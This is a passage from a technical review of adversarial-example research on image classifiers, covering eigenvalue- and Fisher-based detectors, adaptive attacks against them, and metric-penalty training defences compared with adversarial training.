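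They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50 percent. They compared their detector with two earlier ones by Feinman and colleagues. Kernel density estimation checks whether an image's activity in the last hidden layer resembles that of training images with the same label. Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the prediction varies when some neurons are switched off at random. The table shows the results for the eigenvalues and for the two earlier detectors combined.

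| Attack | MNIST, eigenvalues | MNIST, earlier detectors | CIFAR-10, eigenvalues | CIFAR-10, earlier detectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient step (FGM) | 96.1% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 76.4% |
| One step towards a random wrong class (OTCM) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 93.7% | 94.5% |
| Optimisation-based | 95.7% | 95.4% | 99.5% | 93.8% |
| Repeated gradient steps (BIM) | 99.1% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
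| Top eigenvector | 93.1% | 86.0% | 98.0% | 93.5% |

The eigenvalues did better in nine of the ten comparisons, but some of the leads are less than a point. Leads that small mean little, because a second MNIST experiment, apparently with the same set-up where the two experiments overlap, gave AUCs that differed from these by up to 3.5 points.

In that second experiment, detectors trained on one attack also recognised the others, with AUCs between 89 and 99 percent. The detector trained on OTCM recognised FGM images better (98.6 percent) than the detector trained on FGM itself (94.3 percent). Zhao and colleagues did not report this test for CIFAR-10.

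They also did not compare the eigenvalues with confidence alone, but their MNIST results suggest indirectly that the gradients helped with detection too. Bayesian uncertainty had an AUC of 92 percent for OTCM but only 32 percent for FGM and 25 percent for BIM. An AUC below 50 percent means that the adversarial images tended to have less uncertain predictions than the harmless ones. If the eigenvalues only tracked confidence, a detector trained on OTCM should therefore have rated BIM images as less likely to be adversarial than harmless ones. Instead, it reached 97.8 percent on BIM. This is weak evidence, since Bayesian uncertainty and confidence are different measures. Training a random forest on the ten class probabilities would be a more direct test.

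A detector with a high AUC can also perform poorly at a usable false alarm rate. If the scores of harmless and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 95 percent catches only half of the attacks when 1 percent of harmless images trigger an alarm. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend reporting the share of attacks caught at that false alarm rate, but Zhao and colleagues give only the AUC.

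### A detector that uses the weights' Fisher matrix

In *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, Martin and Elster (2019) compute the parameter-space Fisher matrix for a single image. This matrix measures how much the predicted probabilities for that image would change if the network's weights changed slightly. They interpret a large change as a sign that the image does not fit what the network has learned.

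This matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so the method reduces it to a single score in one of three ways. The first is the trace. The second is the squared change in the prediction, as measured by the matrix, after one training step on the image with the predicted class as its label. The third is the same quantity for a step of length one. An image counts as adversarial if its score exceeds a threshold, so the method needs no examples of attacks for training.

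With two classes, the matrix is p(1 − p)hhᵀ, where h is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the weights. The score therefore depends on confidence in the same way as the input metric, but the gradient factor differs. In a linear classifier without biases, h grows in proportion to the input, so a brighter image gets a higher score at the same confidence, whether or not it was attacked. The trace and the third score are identical with two classes, which helps explain why the three scores performed about equally well.

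The table shows how they performed against a ten-step gradient attack with momentum. Martin and Elster report that a one-step gradient attack gave similar results.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | AUC of the three scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 98.5% | 52.5% | 92–94% |
| Fruits-360 (116 classes) | 98.7% | 12.8% | 82–86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 0.2% | 77–79% |

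Detection was worst where the attack was most successful. This may be because a strong attack pushes images well past the decision boundary, where the network makes confident wrong predictions and p(1 − p) is small again. On MNIST, the attack failed on about half of the images, so many of them probably ended up near a boundary. Martin and Elster counted these failed attacks as adversarial images. This explanation is a guess, since there are only three datasets and they also differ in other ways.

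These AUCs are lower than those of Zhao and colleagues, but the networks and attacks were different, and the set-up can change the AUC a great deal. For detecting BIM on CIFAR-10, Martin and Elster quote an AUC of 81 percent from Feinman and colleagues' own paper, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 98.9 percent for the combined Feinman detectors.

### Attackers who know about the detector

The main objection to both detectors is that an attacker can take them into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Martin and Elster report testing their detector against one. The eigenvector attack in the first table uses the metric but doesn't try to evade the detector. In the examples Zhao and colleagues plotted, the eigenvalues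 rose along the attack's path.

The simplest way to evade an eigenvalue detector is to push the input well past the decision boundary. Suppose a linear two-class classifier is 99 percent sure of the correct class. The shortest successful attack raises the eigenvalue 25-fold. An attack twice as long makes the classifier 99 percent sure of the wrong class and returns the eigenvalue to exactly its original value, so no threshold on the eigenvalue can separate the attacked image from the original.

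Raising the network's confidence too far could make the eigenvalue unusually small, which a random forest can also learn to recognise. The attacker can avoid this by aiming for a typical level of confidence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, do this by choosing a natural image from another class and perturbing the input until its logits match that image's. If the match is exact, the class probabilities are the same too, so a Fisher detector could only use differences in the gradients. An attacker could also add the eigenvalues to the attack's objective. The random forest has no useful gradient, but the attacker doesn't need one if the eigenvalues look normal.

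Detectors from this period generally did badly against adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten they examined, including the two that Zhao and colleagues later used for comparison. Bayesian uncertainty was the hardest to defeat. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took perturbations about five times as large, though they were still imperceptible.

Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented thirteen more recent defences, nearly all of which had already undergone some adaptive testing. Two of them, like the Fisher detectors, judged an input by how easily its prediction changes. One added random noise to the input and checked whether the logits shifted. The other combined a noise test with a count of the steps an attack needed to change the prediction. Under the adaptive attacks, neither detected any of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues explain that ordinary attacks tend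 to produce images that are either abnormally close to a boundary or abnormally confident, but an adaptive attack can avoid both. The Fisher detectors were not among the thirteen defences, so these results are only indirect evidence about them.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt strong claims about detection. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust to perturbations of length ε can be turned into a classifier robust to perturbations of length ε/2. Suppose the detector accepts and correctly classifies a normal image, and either rejects or correctly classifies every image within ε of it. Given a version perturbed by at most ε/2, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of that version for an image the detector accepts. The search must succeed because the original image is in range. Any image it finds is within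 ε of the original, so the detector's label for it is correct.

The search would take far too long, but the theorem is useful for checking whether a detection result is plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75 percent robust accuracy against perturbations of Euclidean length 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75 percent robust accuracy at length 1.45, but the best existing classifier had only 30 percent at that length. Tramèr found that the results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art. He left out detectors for which only an AUC was reported, because an AUC gives no useful bound on robust accuracy. The published results of Zhao and colleagues therefore can't be checked this way.

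### Detection in 2026

Recent work tests detectors against adaptive attacks much more often. *USAD* (2026), which compares groups of images statistically, gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the detector. *GeoDetect* (2026), a detector for models that combine images and text, lets the attacker know the detection score but not the detector's reference batch of clean images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) did not test a Fisher detector in *Learning to Verify*, but their results are the most relevant to the Fisher detectors. They directly attacked the score of a detector that rejects low-confidence predictions. Its AUC fell to between 2 and 9 percent on three image datasets, so it usually scored adversarial images as more normal than clean ones. The detector accepted 97 to nearly 100 percent of the successful attacks. High confidence also shrinks the factor p(1 − p), so an eigenvalue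 detector would have to rely on the gradients or flag eigenvalues that are too small.

Their own method trains a second copy of the classifier on attacks designed to fool both copies. It rejects an input if the second copy gives too little probability to the first copy's prediction. When they attacked this detector directly, limiting the change to each pixel, its AUC was 79 to 81 percent. It still accepted 51 to 58 percent of the successful attacks at a false alarm rate of about 5 percent. Without training on attacks designed to fool both copies, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell to about 1 percent.

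The protection also depended on the type of perturbation. The detector had not been trained on attacks that limited Euclidean length instead, and it accepted about 95 percent of the successful ones on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, it accepted 38 percent.

*GraphRectify* (2026), by the same two researchers, adapts a detector trained for one network to work with another, and uses only detector-aware attacks in its final evaluation. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports higher detection rates under adaptive attack, between 84 and 90 percent, but its attacker does not know a secret string of bits that the detector uses. The Fisher detectors have no such secret, so anyone with a copy of the network can compute the same eigenvalues.

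## Training a network to have a smaller metric

If large eigenvalues make a network easier to attack, reducing them during training might help defend it. The usual method is to add a penalty that grows with the size of the metric to the training loss. The benchmark for such penalties is adversarial training, which searches for an attack on each training image and then trains the network on the attacked image. Under strong attacks, most penalties have helped far less than adversarial training, and one did worse than no defence.

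### Penalising the Jacobian

The most direct target is the trace of the logit metric, JᵀJ, which equals the squared Frobenius norm ‖J‖²_F, the sum of the squared entries of J. The top eigenvalue can't exceed the trace, so pushing the trace towards zero pushes the top eigenvalue down too. Training then minimises

loss + β‖J‖²_F

averaged over the training images, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In a linear classifier J is the weight matrix, so this is ordinary weight decay, which keeps weights small. In a deeper network it acts on the slope of the whole function near each training image, and individual weights can stay large if their effects cancel.

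The exact penalty takes one backward pass per class, and the optimiser must then differentiate through all of those passes to find how the weights affect it. A random projection needs only one backward pass, which computes the gradient of vᵀz, where v is a random unit vector with one entry for each of the C classes. This gradient is Jᵀv, and on average C‖Jᵀv‖² equals ‖J‖²_F. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) penalised a random projection and found no loss of accuracy compared with the full norm. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019), Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida also found a negligible difference between one projection and the exact norm for a small network trained on MNIST, both in accuracy and in the size of the Jacobian. One projection is a noisy estimate for a single image, with a standard deviation of up to 1.2 times the true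 value for ten classes. Averaging over a batch reduces this to about 12 percent for 100 images with similar Jacobians.

Later papers vary the method. *Likelihood Landscapes* (2020) multiplies each class's row of J by that class's predicted probability before taking the norm. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) also draws random directions u in the input space and computes ‖Ju‖² with a forward pass, and it recommends choosing directions perpendicular to the input. This makes sense for a ReLU network without biases, because shrinking only the perpendicular part of the gradient turns it towards the input, which moves the estimated decision boundary further away.

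Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, gave the Jacobian penalty a theoretical basis. Suppose that an image of class y lies at distance r from the boundary with class j. Over that distance the gap z_y − z_j has to fall to zero, and it can fall by at most √2‖J‖ per unit of length. The distance is therefore at least

r ≥ (z_y − z_j) / (√2 max‖J‖)

where the maximum is over a ball around the image that reaches the boundary, and ‖J‖² is the top eigenvalue of the logit metric. The published theorem has √2 in the numerator, which makes the bound twice too large. For example, take a network with one input x and outputs x and −x. At x = 1 the boundary is at distance 1, but the published formula guarantees a distance of 2.

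Sokolić and colleagues wanted a large margin mainly because it limits the generalisation error, the difference between a network's error rates on training data and on new data, so their experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test images. With 1,000 MNIST training images, the Jacobian penalty gave 96.0 percent accuracy, compared with 94.0 percent for weight decay. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to a batch-normalised network raised accuracy from 60.9 to 66.2 percent with 2,500 training images, and from 87.4 to 89.0 percent with all 50,000. These gains are useful when data are scarce, but they don't measure resistance to attacks.

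In that work J was the Jacobian of the probabilities. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* found that penalising the Jacobian of the logits instead worked somewhat better on 2,000 MNIST images. One likely reason is that a network can shrink the Jacobian of the probabilities just by becoming more confident. With two classes, the gradient of one class's probability p is p(1 − p)g, where g is the gradient of the logit difference. If g stays the same, raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 cuts the squared length of this gradient by a factor of about 640.

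Sokolić and colleagues penalised the trace instead of the top eigenvalue because they thought the eigenvalue would require a singular value decomposition at every training step. It takes less computation to find the top eigenvector v by power iteration and then differentiate ‖Jv‖² with v held constant. This gives the exact gradient of the top eigenvalue as long as no other eigenvalue equals it.

### A Fisher penalty without the Jacobian

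Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, set out to penalise the top eigenvalue of the Fisher metric, G. They saw two obstacles: G is huge, and its top eigenvalue has no explicit formula. To get round the first, they wrote the metric as G = BᵀSB, where B is the Jacobian of the probabilities and S is the Fisher matrix of the probabilities themselves, and then penalised S in place of G. To get round the second, they replaced the top eigenvalue of S by its trace. The result was the penalty

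β Σᵢ 1/pᵢ

The first replacement is a mistake because S contains no derivatives with respect to the input, so it gives no information about the network's sensitivity to a perturbation. Two networks that give an image the same probabilities receive the same penalty, even if one has gradients a thousand times as long. A small matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as G exists, but it contains the class gradients.

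With two classes, the penalty increases as the softmax factor p(1 − p) in the Fisher metric decreases, because the sum 1/p + 1/(1 − p) equals 1/(p(1 − p)).

| Probability of the predicted class | Shen penalty, Σ 1/pᵢ | Softmax factor in G, p(1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 0.0099 |

The two columns are consistent with G = BᵀSB because B also contains the factor p(1 − p). The factor enters G twice through B and S cancels it only once, so leaving out B reverses the effect of confidence.

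Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, derived the correct penalty for logistic regression with weights w, which is ‖w‖²p(1 − p). They point out that it encourages small weights and confident predictions. The Shen penalty instead discourages confident predictions and is smallest when all classes are equally likely.

Its effect is strong at the settings that Shen and colleagues used. With ten classes, β = 0.02 and the usual cross-entropy loss, the total loss on an image is lowest when the true class has a probability of about 31 percent and each of the others has 7.7 percent. The network can still classify the image correctly, since only the ranking of the classes matters. But a network that gave the true class 99 percent could reach those probabilities by dividing its logits by about five, which would leave every decision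 boundary where it was. This would also hardly change the Fisher metric's softmax-weighted sensitivity to the true class's lead over the others, because the softmax factor would rise by almost the same factor as the squared gradients fell.

The experiments gave mixed results. At a perturbation length of 6, the top-eigenvector attack of Zhao and colleagues fooled the defended MNIST network less than 10 percent of the time. Three other one-step attacks of the same size, with a slightly smaller β, succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The higher rate is the relevant one because a defence should be judged by the strongest attack against it. The network's clean accuracy was 98.8 percent. A length of 6 is very large for MNIST, equivalent to changing every pixel by about a fifth of its range.

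Shen and colleagues also ran nine attacks on MNIST designed to find small successful perturbations. In their table, the average distances were 1.2 to 1.7 times as large with the penalty as without it (the text gives 1.3 to 1.8). But the distances for the four Euclidean attacks are probably mean squared pixel differences, not lengths. The table gives 0.00584 for a step along the loss gradient on the undefended network. As a mean square over 784 pixels, that is a length of 2.14, close to the 2.11 that Zhao and colleagues measured for a similar network. If the distances are mean squares, the penalty lengthened the Euclidean perturbations by only 11 to 31 percent. For the three attacks that limit the largest pixel change, the distances grew by about 50 to 60 percent.

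### The Fisher-Rao distance

The Fisher metric measures infinitesimal changes, but an attack takes a step of some finite size. The Fisher-Rao distance extends the metric to any two predictions p and q. It is the length of the shortest path between them, measured by the Fisher metric along the way:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ))

The formula comes from replacing each probability pᵢ with 2√pᵢ. The squares of these numbers add up to 4, so every prediction becomes a point on a sphere of radius 2. In these coordinates the Fisher metric is ordinary Euclidean length, so the distance between two predictions p and q is the length of the shortest arc joining them on the sphere. That length is the radius times the angle between the two points, and the cosine of the angle is Σ √(pᵢqᵢ).

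For small changes, d², dxᵀG dx and twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence are approximately equal. For large changes, they can differ widely. If a two-class network moves from even odds to a logit difference of 6, ½ dxᵀG dx is 4.5, the divergence is 2.31 and ½d² is 1.08. The divergence has no upper limit, whereas d never exceeds π.

In *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021) use this distance in a variant of adversarial training called FIRE. It is based on TRADES, an existing method whose loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus β times the divergence between the predictions for the clean image and for a perturbed copy. PGD chooses the perturbed copy to make this divergence large. FIRE replaces the divergence with d², both in PGD's search and in the loss.

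If the perturbations were tiny, both methods would penalise the top eigenvalue λ of the Fisher metric G, because the largest divergence within a length ε is about ½ε²λ. FIRE does not compute G itself. Shen and colleagues tried to penalise the same eigenvalue. With perturbations of realistic size, up to about 1.7 in Euclidean length for a CIFAR-10 image, the result of the search also depends on how the network deviates from its linear approximation.

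Picot and colleagues trained the same networks with both losses and tested them with AutoAttack, limiting the change to each pixel.

| Dataset | Clean, TRADES | Clean, FIRE | AutoAttack, TRADES | AutoAttack, FIRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.27% | 99.22% | 94.27% | 94.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.84% | 85.98% | 50.47% | 51.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.62% | 61.03% | 25.89% | 26.42% |

The gain in robust accuracy is at most one percentage point, and on MNIST it is within the variation between training runs. It also depends on the settings. In a second comparison on CIFAR-10, TRADES had higher accuracy than FIRE under AutoAttack (52.12 percent versus 51.45) but lower clean accuracy (84.79 percent). Picot and colleagues rank FIRE first in that comparison because they average clean and robust accuracy.

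By the published formulas, FIRE's penalty also had about four times the weight of TRADES's, because the researchers used β = 12 for FIRE and 6 for TRADES, and d² is about twice the divergence for small changes. They chose 12 to match the clean accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10, which is a reasonable way to make the comparison fair on that dataset, but they kept the same value for the other datasets.

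FIRE also trained about 20 percent faster on CIFAR-10, in 11 hours instead of nearly 14. A plausible reason is a difference between the two programs. Picot and colleagues suggest instead that FIRE is faster because their distance takes five operations and the divergence takes six, but this is unlikely, since either calculation involves only ten probabilities per image and takes negligible time compared with running the network.

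### Partial isometry

*Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry* (Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye, 2024) derives a target for how small the eigenvalues need to be, which a penalty that only pushes them down does not provide. Let δ be the Fisher-Rao distance from the network's prediction to the nearest prediction of a different class. A perturbation of length ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ moves the prediction by about ε√λ, so, to first order, no perturbation of length ε can change the class if every eigenvalue is at most δ²/ε².

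They then ask for more than this, namely that all C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues equal δ²/ε². The network would then stretch every direction outside the kernel by the same factor, which makes it a partial isometry up to scale. The penalty is

(β / (C − 1)²) ‖K − (δ²/ε²) I‖_F

where K is a matrix with C − 1 rows that has the same nonzero eigenvalues as G. Unlike the Shen penalty, it includes the Jacobian. Robustness doesn't require equality, since a direction in which the prediction barely changes does no harm. Shi-Garrier and colleagues chose it because it worked better in their experiments.

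The weak point is the approximation of δ, the distance from the prediction to the decision boundary. To save computation, the method uses the distance to the point where all classes are equally likely, which is never smaller than δ. With ten classes and a fully confident prediction, δ is 1.57 and the substitute is 2.50, so the target eigenvalue is 2.5 times as high as it should be. The error is worst at the boundary, so the penalty's target is least accurate for the images that are easiest to attack. If two classes each have a probability of one half, for example, δ is zero but the substitute is still 2.21.

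For MNIST, they set ε to 5.6, the largest Euclidean length of a perturbation that changes each pixel by at most 0.2. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the partial isometry network appeared very robust. Its accuracy fell to 50 percent only when the attack could change each pixel by 0.4, compared with 0.325 for the adversarially trained network and 0.2 for the undefended network. The results under AutoAttack were very different. The table shows accuracy under attack, averaged over ten runs, and includes the Jacobian and Shen penalties.

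| Training method | Clean images | Euclidean length 1.5 | Pixel change 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 99.01% | 35.70% | 10.38% |
| Shen and colleagues | 98.84% | 1.68% | 0.03% |
| Jacobian penalty | 98.95% | 38.74% | 13.30% |
| Partial isometry | 96.51% | 43.38% | 22.15% |
| Adversarial training | 98.98% | 73.34% | 95.43% |

The original table lists 0.15 for the Euclidean attack and 1.5 for the pixel attack. This must be a mix-up, because pixels between 0 and 1 can't change by 1.5.

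Partial isometry kept 22 percent accuracy against AutoAttack at a pixel change of 0.15, although it had kept 50 percent against PGD at a larger change of 0.4. PGD had evidently missed many adversarial examples. The Jacobian penalty raised accuracy by about three points over no defence, and the Shen penalty lost nearly all of the accuracy that the undefended network had kept. Adversarial training gave far higher accuracy than all three, even against the Euclidean attack, which was not used in training.

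On CIFAR-10, partial isometry reached 40 percent accuracy under PGD with pixel changes of up to 8/255, compared with 4 percent for each of the other two penalties and 67 percent for adversarial training. But Shi-Garrier and colleagues computed these attacks on a separate, undefended network and then transferred them. An attacker with access to the defended network would probably do better, so the 40 percent probably overstates its robustness. Partial isometry also reduced clean accuracy from 93 to 77 percent.

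In *Isometric representations in neural networks improve robustness*, Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2025) use a looser kind of isometry. For pairs of training images in the same class, they penalize any difference between the distance separating the images and the distance separating their hidden activities. They argue that an isometry can't have large derivatives. That is true of an exact isometry, but the penalty only constrains pairs of training images, which are usually much further apart than an image and its adversarial version, so the network could still change sharply between training images.

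The experiments tested the method only against a one-step gradient attack. Stronger penalties increased resistance to the attack, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85 percent without the penalty to 79 percent at β = 1 and 25 percent at β = 10. Weak penalties slightly improved accuracy. The CIFAR-10 experiment trained only the layers on top of an existing network, so the penalty could not affect that network's sensitivity to pixel changes.

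### Comparison with adversarial training

For small perturbations, training on attacked images has about the same effect as penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, the loss rises, to first order, by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Penalising that sum avoids having to search for attacks. Because the loss is computed for the true label, the gradient's squared length is the trace of the "empirical Fisher" matrix, and it also shrinks as the network becomes confident of the right answer.

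This penalty has the best results at scale. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) applied it to ImageNet and reported robustness competitive with adversarial training in a fraction of the training time. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tested it with AutoAttack on a Swin Transformer, an image model that starts from pretrained weights. With pixel changes of up to 4/255, the penalised network kept 51.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56.1 percent for the best adversarial training, but it was slightly more accurate on clean images. Its training used no attacked images and took 60 percent as much computation as adversarial training with a three-step search.

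The results differ greatly from those in the MNIST table, probably in part because of the size of the perturbation. A gradient predicts the effect of a change of 4/255 much better than that of a change of 0.15, which is almost ten times as large. The penalties also differ, since the sum of absolute values, unlike the Frobenius norm, matches the attack on individual pixels. No single experiment has varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

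Some reported improvements over adversarial training were measured with weaker tests. *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combines the Jacobian penalty with a penalty on the loss gradient at selected pixels. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network kept 57.6 percent accuracy under PGD, compared with 46.1 percent for an adversarially trained network. However, the PGD attack took only seven steps, and the paper describes no test with AutoAttack.

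Two other results in the same paper are reasons for caution. First, an attack called ZOO, which uses only the network's outputs, fooled the defended network on 49 percent of 200 images, while PGD, which has full access to the gradients, fooled it on 42 percent. An attack without gradients should not normally do better, and when it does, the defence may be hiding the gradients. The comparison is rough because the two attacks may have had different size limits. Second, the Jacobian norms that Liu and colleagues measured at each layer were close to zero in the undefended network, which PGD fooled every time, and much larger in the defended ones, so a smaller Jacobian norm by this measure does not explain why the defended networks were more robust.

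Adversarial training can shrink the metric without an explicit penalty. In measurements by Zhang and colleagues, the metric's mean top eigenvalue fell by about two thirds for an image classifier. The main advantage over the penalties is that adversarial training searches for failures at the distance where attacks happen, whereas a derivative at a training image describes the network's behavior only very close to that image. However, training takes roughly eleven times as long with a ten-step search, which adds ten forward and backward passes to every training step. Adversarially trained networks also need careful testing, because their accuracy can be lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, as in the 2025 study of catastrophic overfitting.

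As of 2026, the most promising use of the metric is to help choose the perturbations in adversarial training. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, the network trained on perturbations along the top Fisher eigenvector beat those trained with PGD and TRADES by more than five percentage points under AutoAttack. That lead is much larger than FIRE's, but the method's own developers measured it, on one architecture, and their results on a dataset with 200 classes were disappointing.

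## When a small metric does not mean robustness

A small top eigenvalue at an input means very small perturbations barely change the output, but a slightly larger one may still change the predicted class. One cause is saturation, where the derivatives are close to zero even though a decision boundary is nearby. It can also happen because the metric changes between the input and the boundary, or because the attacker's limit applies to each pixel instead of to the perturbation's Euclidean length.

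### Scaling the logits

Multiplying all of a network's logits by a positive number s leaves its decisions, and so its decision boundaries, unchanged, but it can shrink the Fisher metric almost to zero. The Jacobian grows by a factor of s, which alone would multiply the metric by s². But the probabilities also move towards 0 and 1. With two classes and a logit gap of m, the softmax factor p(1 − p) falls roughly as exp(−sm), which outweighs s² when s is large.

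The table shows the effect for an input with a gap of 2, where the gradient of the gap has length one.

| Scale | Logit gap | p(1 − p) | Squared gradient length | Top Fisher eigenvalue | Gap divided by gradient length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.105 | 1 | 0.105 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.000045 | 25 | 0.0011 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |

Scaling the logits by ten makes the top Fisher eigenvalue about 500,000 times smaller and the logit metric 100 times larger. The network looks far more robust by the first measure and far less robust by the second, but the decision boundary has not moved. Only the estimated distance to the boundary, in the last column, stays the same in every row, as it should.

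Dividing the logits by ten would also shrink the Fisher eigenvalue, to 0.0025, because p(1 − p) can't rise above 0.25 to make up for the smaller gradient. A penalty on confident predictions, like the one Shen and colleagues used, can have this effect. Even without such a penalty, logit scales differ between networks. Longer training tends to raise them, because larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy loss even after a network classifies every training image correctly.

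Rounding is a further problem because most training code uses single-precision numbers, in which 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ rounds to 1. Once the gap exceeds about 17, the computed probability p of the predicted class is exactly 1. The loss gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so it becomes exactly zero, and an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in.

Carlini and Wagner found this fault in defensive distillation, a defence that spreads the logits far apart by changing the scale of the softmax during training. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), some earlier attacks failed on distilled networks because the gradients they used had rounded to zero. One of those attacks succeeded when it used an objective that avoided the rounding.

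### Saturated neurons

Comparing the two metrics can expose a saturated softmax, but not saturated neurons inside the network, because those shrink the Jacobian. Suppose a network has one input x and its logit gap is tanh(kx), so the boundary is at x = 0 for every positive k. At x = 1, raising k from 1 to 10 reduces the squared slope from 0.18 to 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The estimated distance to the boundary, which is the gap divided by its slope, rises from 1.8 to about 12 million, although the true distance is 1 in both cases. Rescaling the logits doesn't correct this, because it multiplies the gap and its slope by the same number.

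Nayebi and Ganguli trained their networks to saturate. They took the idea from biology, where the branches of a neuron can act like switches that small changes in the input do not flip. Their training penalty covers every layer, including the logits, and pushes each neuron towards a flat part of its activation function. For ReLU the penalty is max(0, u), where u is the neuron's summed input, and for a sigmoid it is the slope at u. They raised the penalty's weight gradually from zero during training.

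They tested the networks on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This one-step attack raises or lowers each pixel by a fixed amount, here 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the sign of the loss gradient for that pixel. The table gives accuracy on clean and attacked images.

| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Clean, saturating training | FGSM, ordinary training | FGSM, adversarial training | FGSM, saturating training |
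| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid | 97.6% | 92.3% | 97.0% | 0% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| ReLU | 98.1% | 92.3% | 95.2% | 0.4% | 91.0% | 94.6% |
| Convolutional | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 5.6% | 83.8% | 98.5% |

The saturated networks did better under attack than the adversarially trained ones, even though their training included no attacked images. They also resisted stronger attacks designed to produce a chosen wrong class. In some cases, such as making the network classify a 3 as a 7, the attack failed even after 30 million gradient steps. An attack that also estimates second derivatives usually fooled the ordinary network within one or two iterations, but mostly failed on the saturated one after 1,000.

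To explain these results, Nayebi and Ganguli computed the Fisher metric along straight lines from an image of one class to an image of another. In the ordinary network, the output changed smoothly along the line, and several singular values of the Jacobian grew where the predicted class changed. In the saturated network, the metric was nearly zero except for sharp peaks where the predicted class changed, and only one singular value grew there. They concluded that an attacker could move far through the saturated network's input space without changing the output, and would have few directions to exploit.

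The path does have flat stretches, where the metric is near zero, but they are weak evidence of robustness. A path's length under the Fisher metric is at least the Fisher-Rao distance between the predictions at its two ends. That distance is π between full confidence in one class and full confidence in another. Saturation can't reduce the length below π, so if most of the path is flat, the prediction has to change within a short stretch. A metric near zero at the image doesn't show how far away that stretch is.

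### Why the attacks failed

A few months of research were not needed to find a simpler explanation for the failed attacks.

In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge explained in April 2017 that the gradients had rounded to zero. They trained their own saturated networks with the same penalty, then attacked them with plain FGSM and with FGSM using a more stable gradient estimate.

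| Network | Clean images | Plain FGSM | FGSM with stable gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saturated sigmoid | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| Saturated ReLU | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98 percent of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. The whole gradient was zero for 97.9 percent of the images, so FGSM left them unchanged. It succeeded on 62 percent of the remaining images.

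To stabilise the sigmoid network's gradients, Brendel and Bethge reduced the gain, a number that multiplies each neuron's summed input. They computed the gradient in this less saturated copy of the network and tested the resulting images on the original. In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the last layer's outputs instead.

They describe the reduction in gain as modest, but in their plot the attack works well at gains below a thousandth of the original. At a thousandth of the original gain, a sigmoid neuron with a summed input of 20 has an activity of 0.505 instead of nearly 1. So unless the summed inputs are in the thousands, the copy is a much smoother network, and its gradient is not a more exact version of the original's. The result still holds, because the images fool the original network.

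Brendel and Bethge had no access to the original code, and they did not report testing a convolutional network or the attacks aimed at a chosen class. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown the robustness to be more than a numerical effect. *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (2021) goes further and treats the defence as broken. It also points out that a moderate perturbation can push some saturated neurons from one flat region to the opposite one.

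The original results also suggest that the attacks were at fault. Nayebi and Ganguli describe the 30-million-step attack as having no limit on perturbation size. A large enough perturbation can turn a 3 into an actual image of a 7, which the network would nearly always classify as a 7. A successful perturbation therefore existed, and the attack failed to find it.

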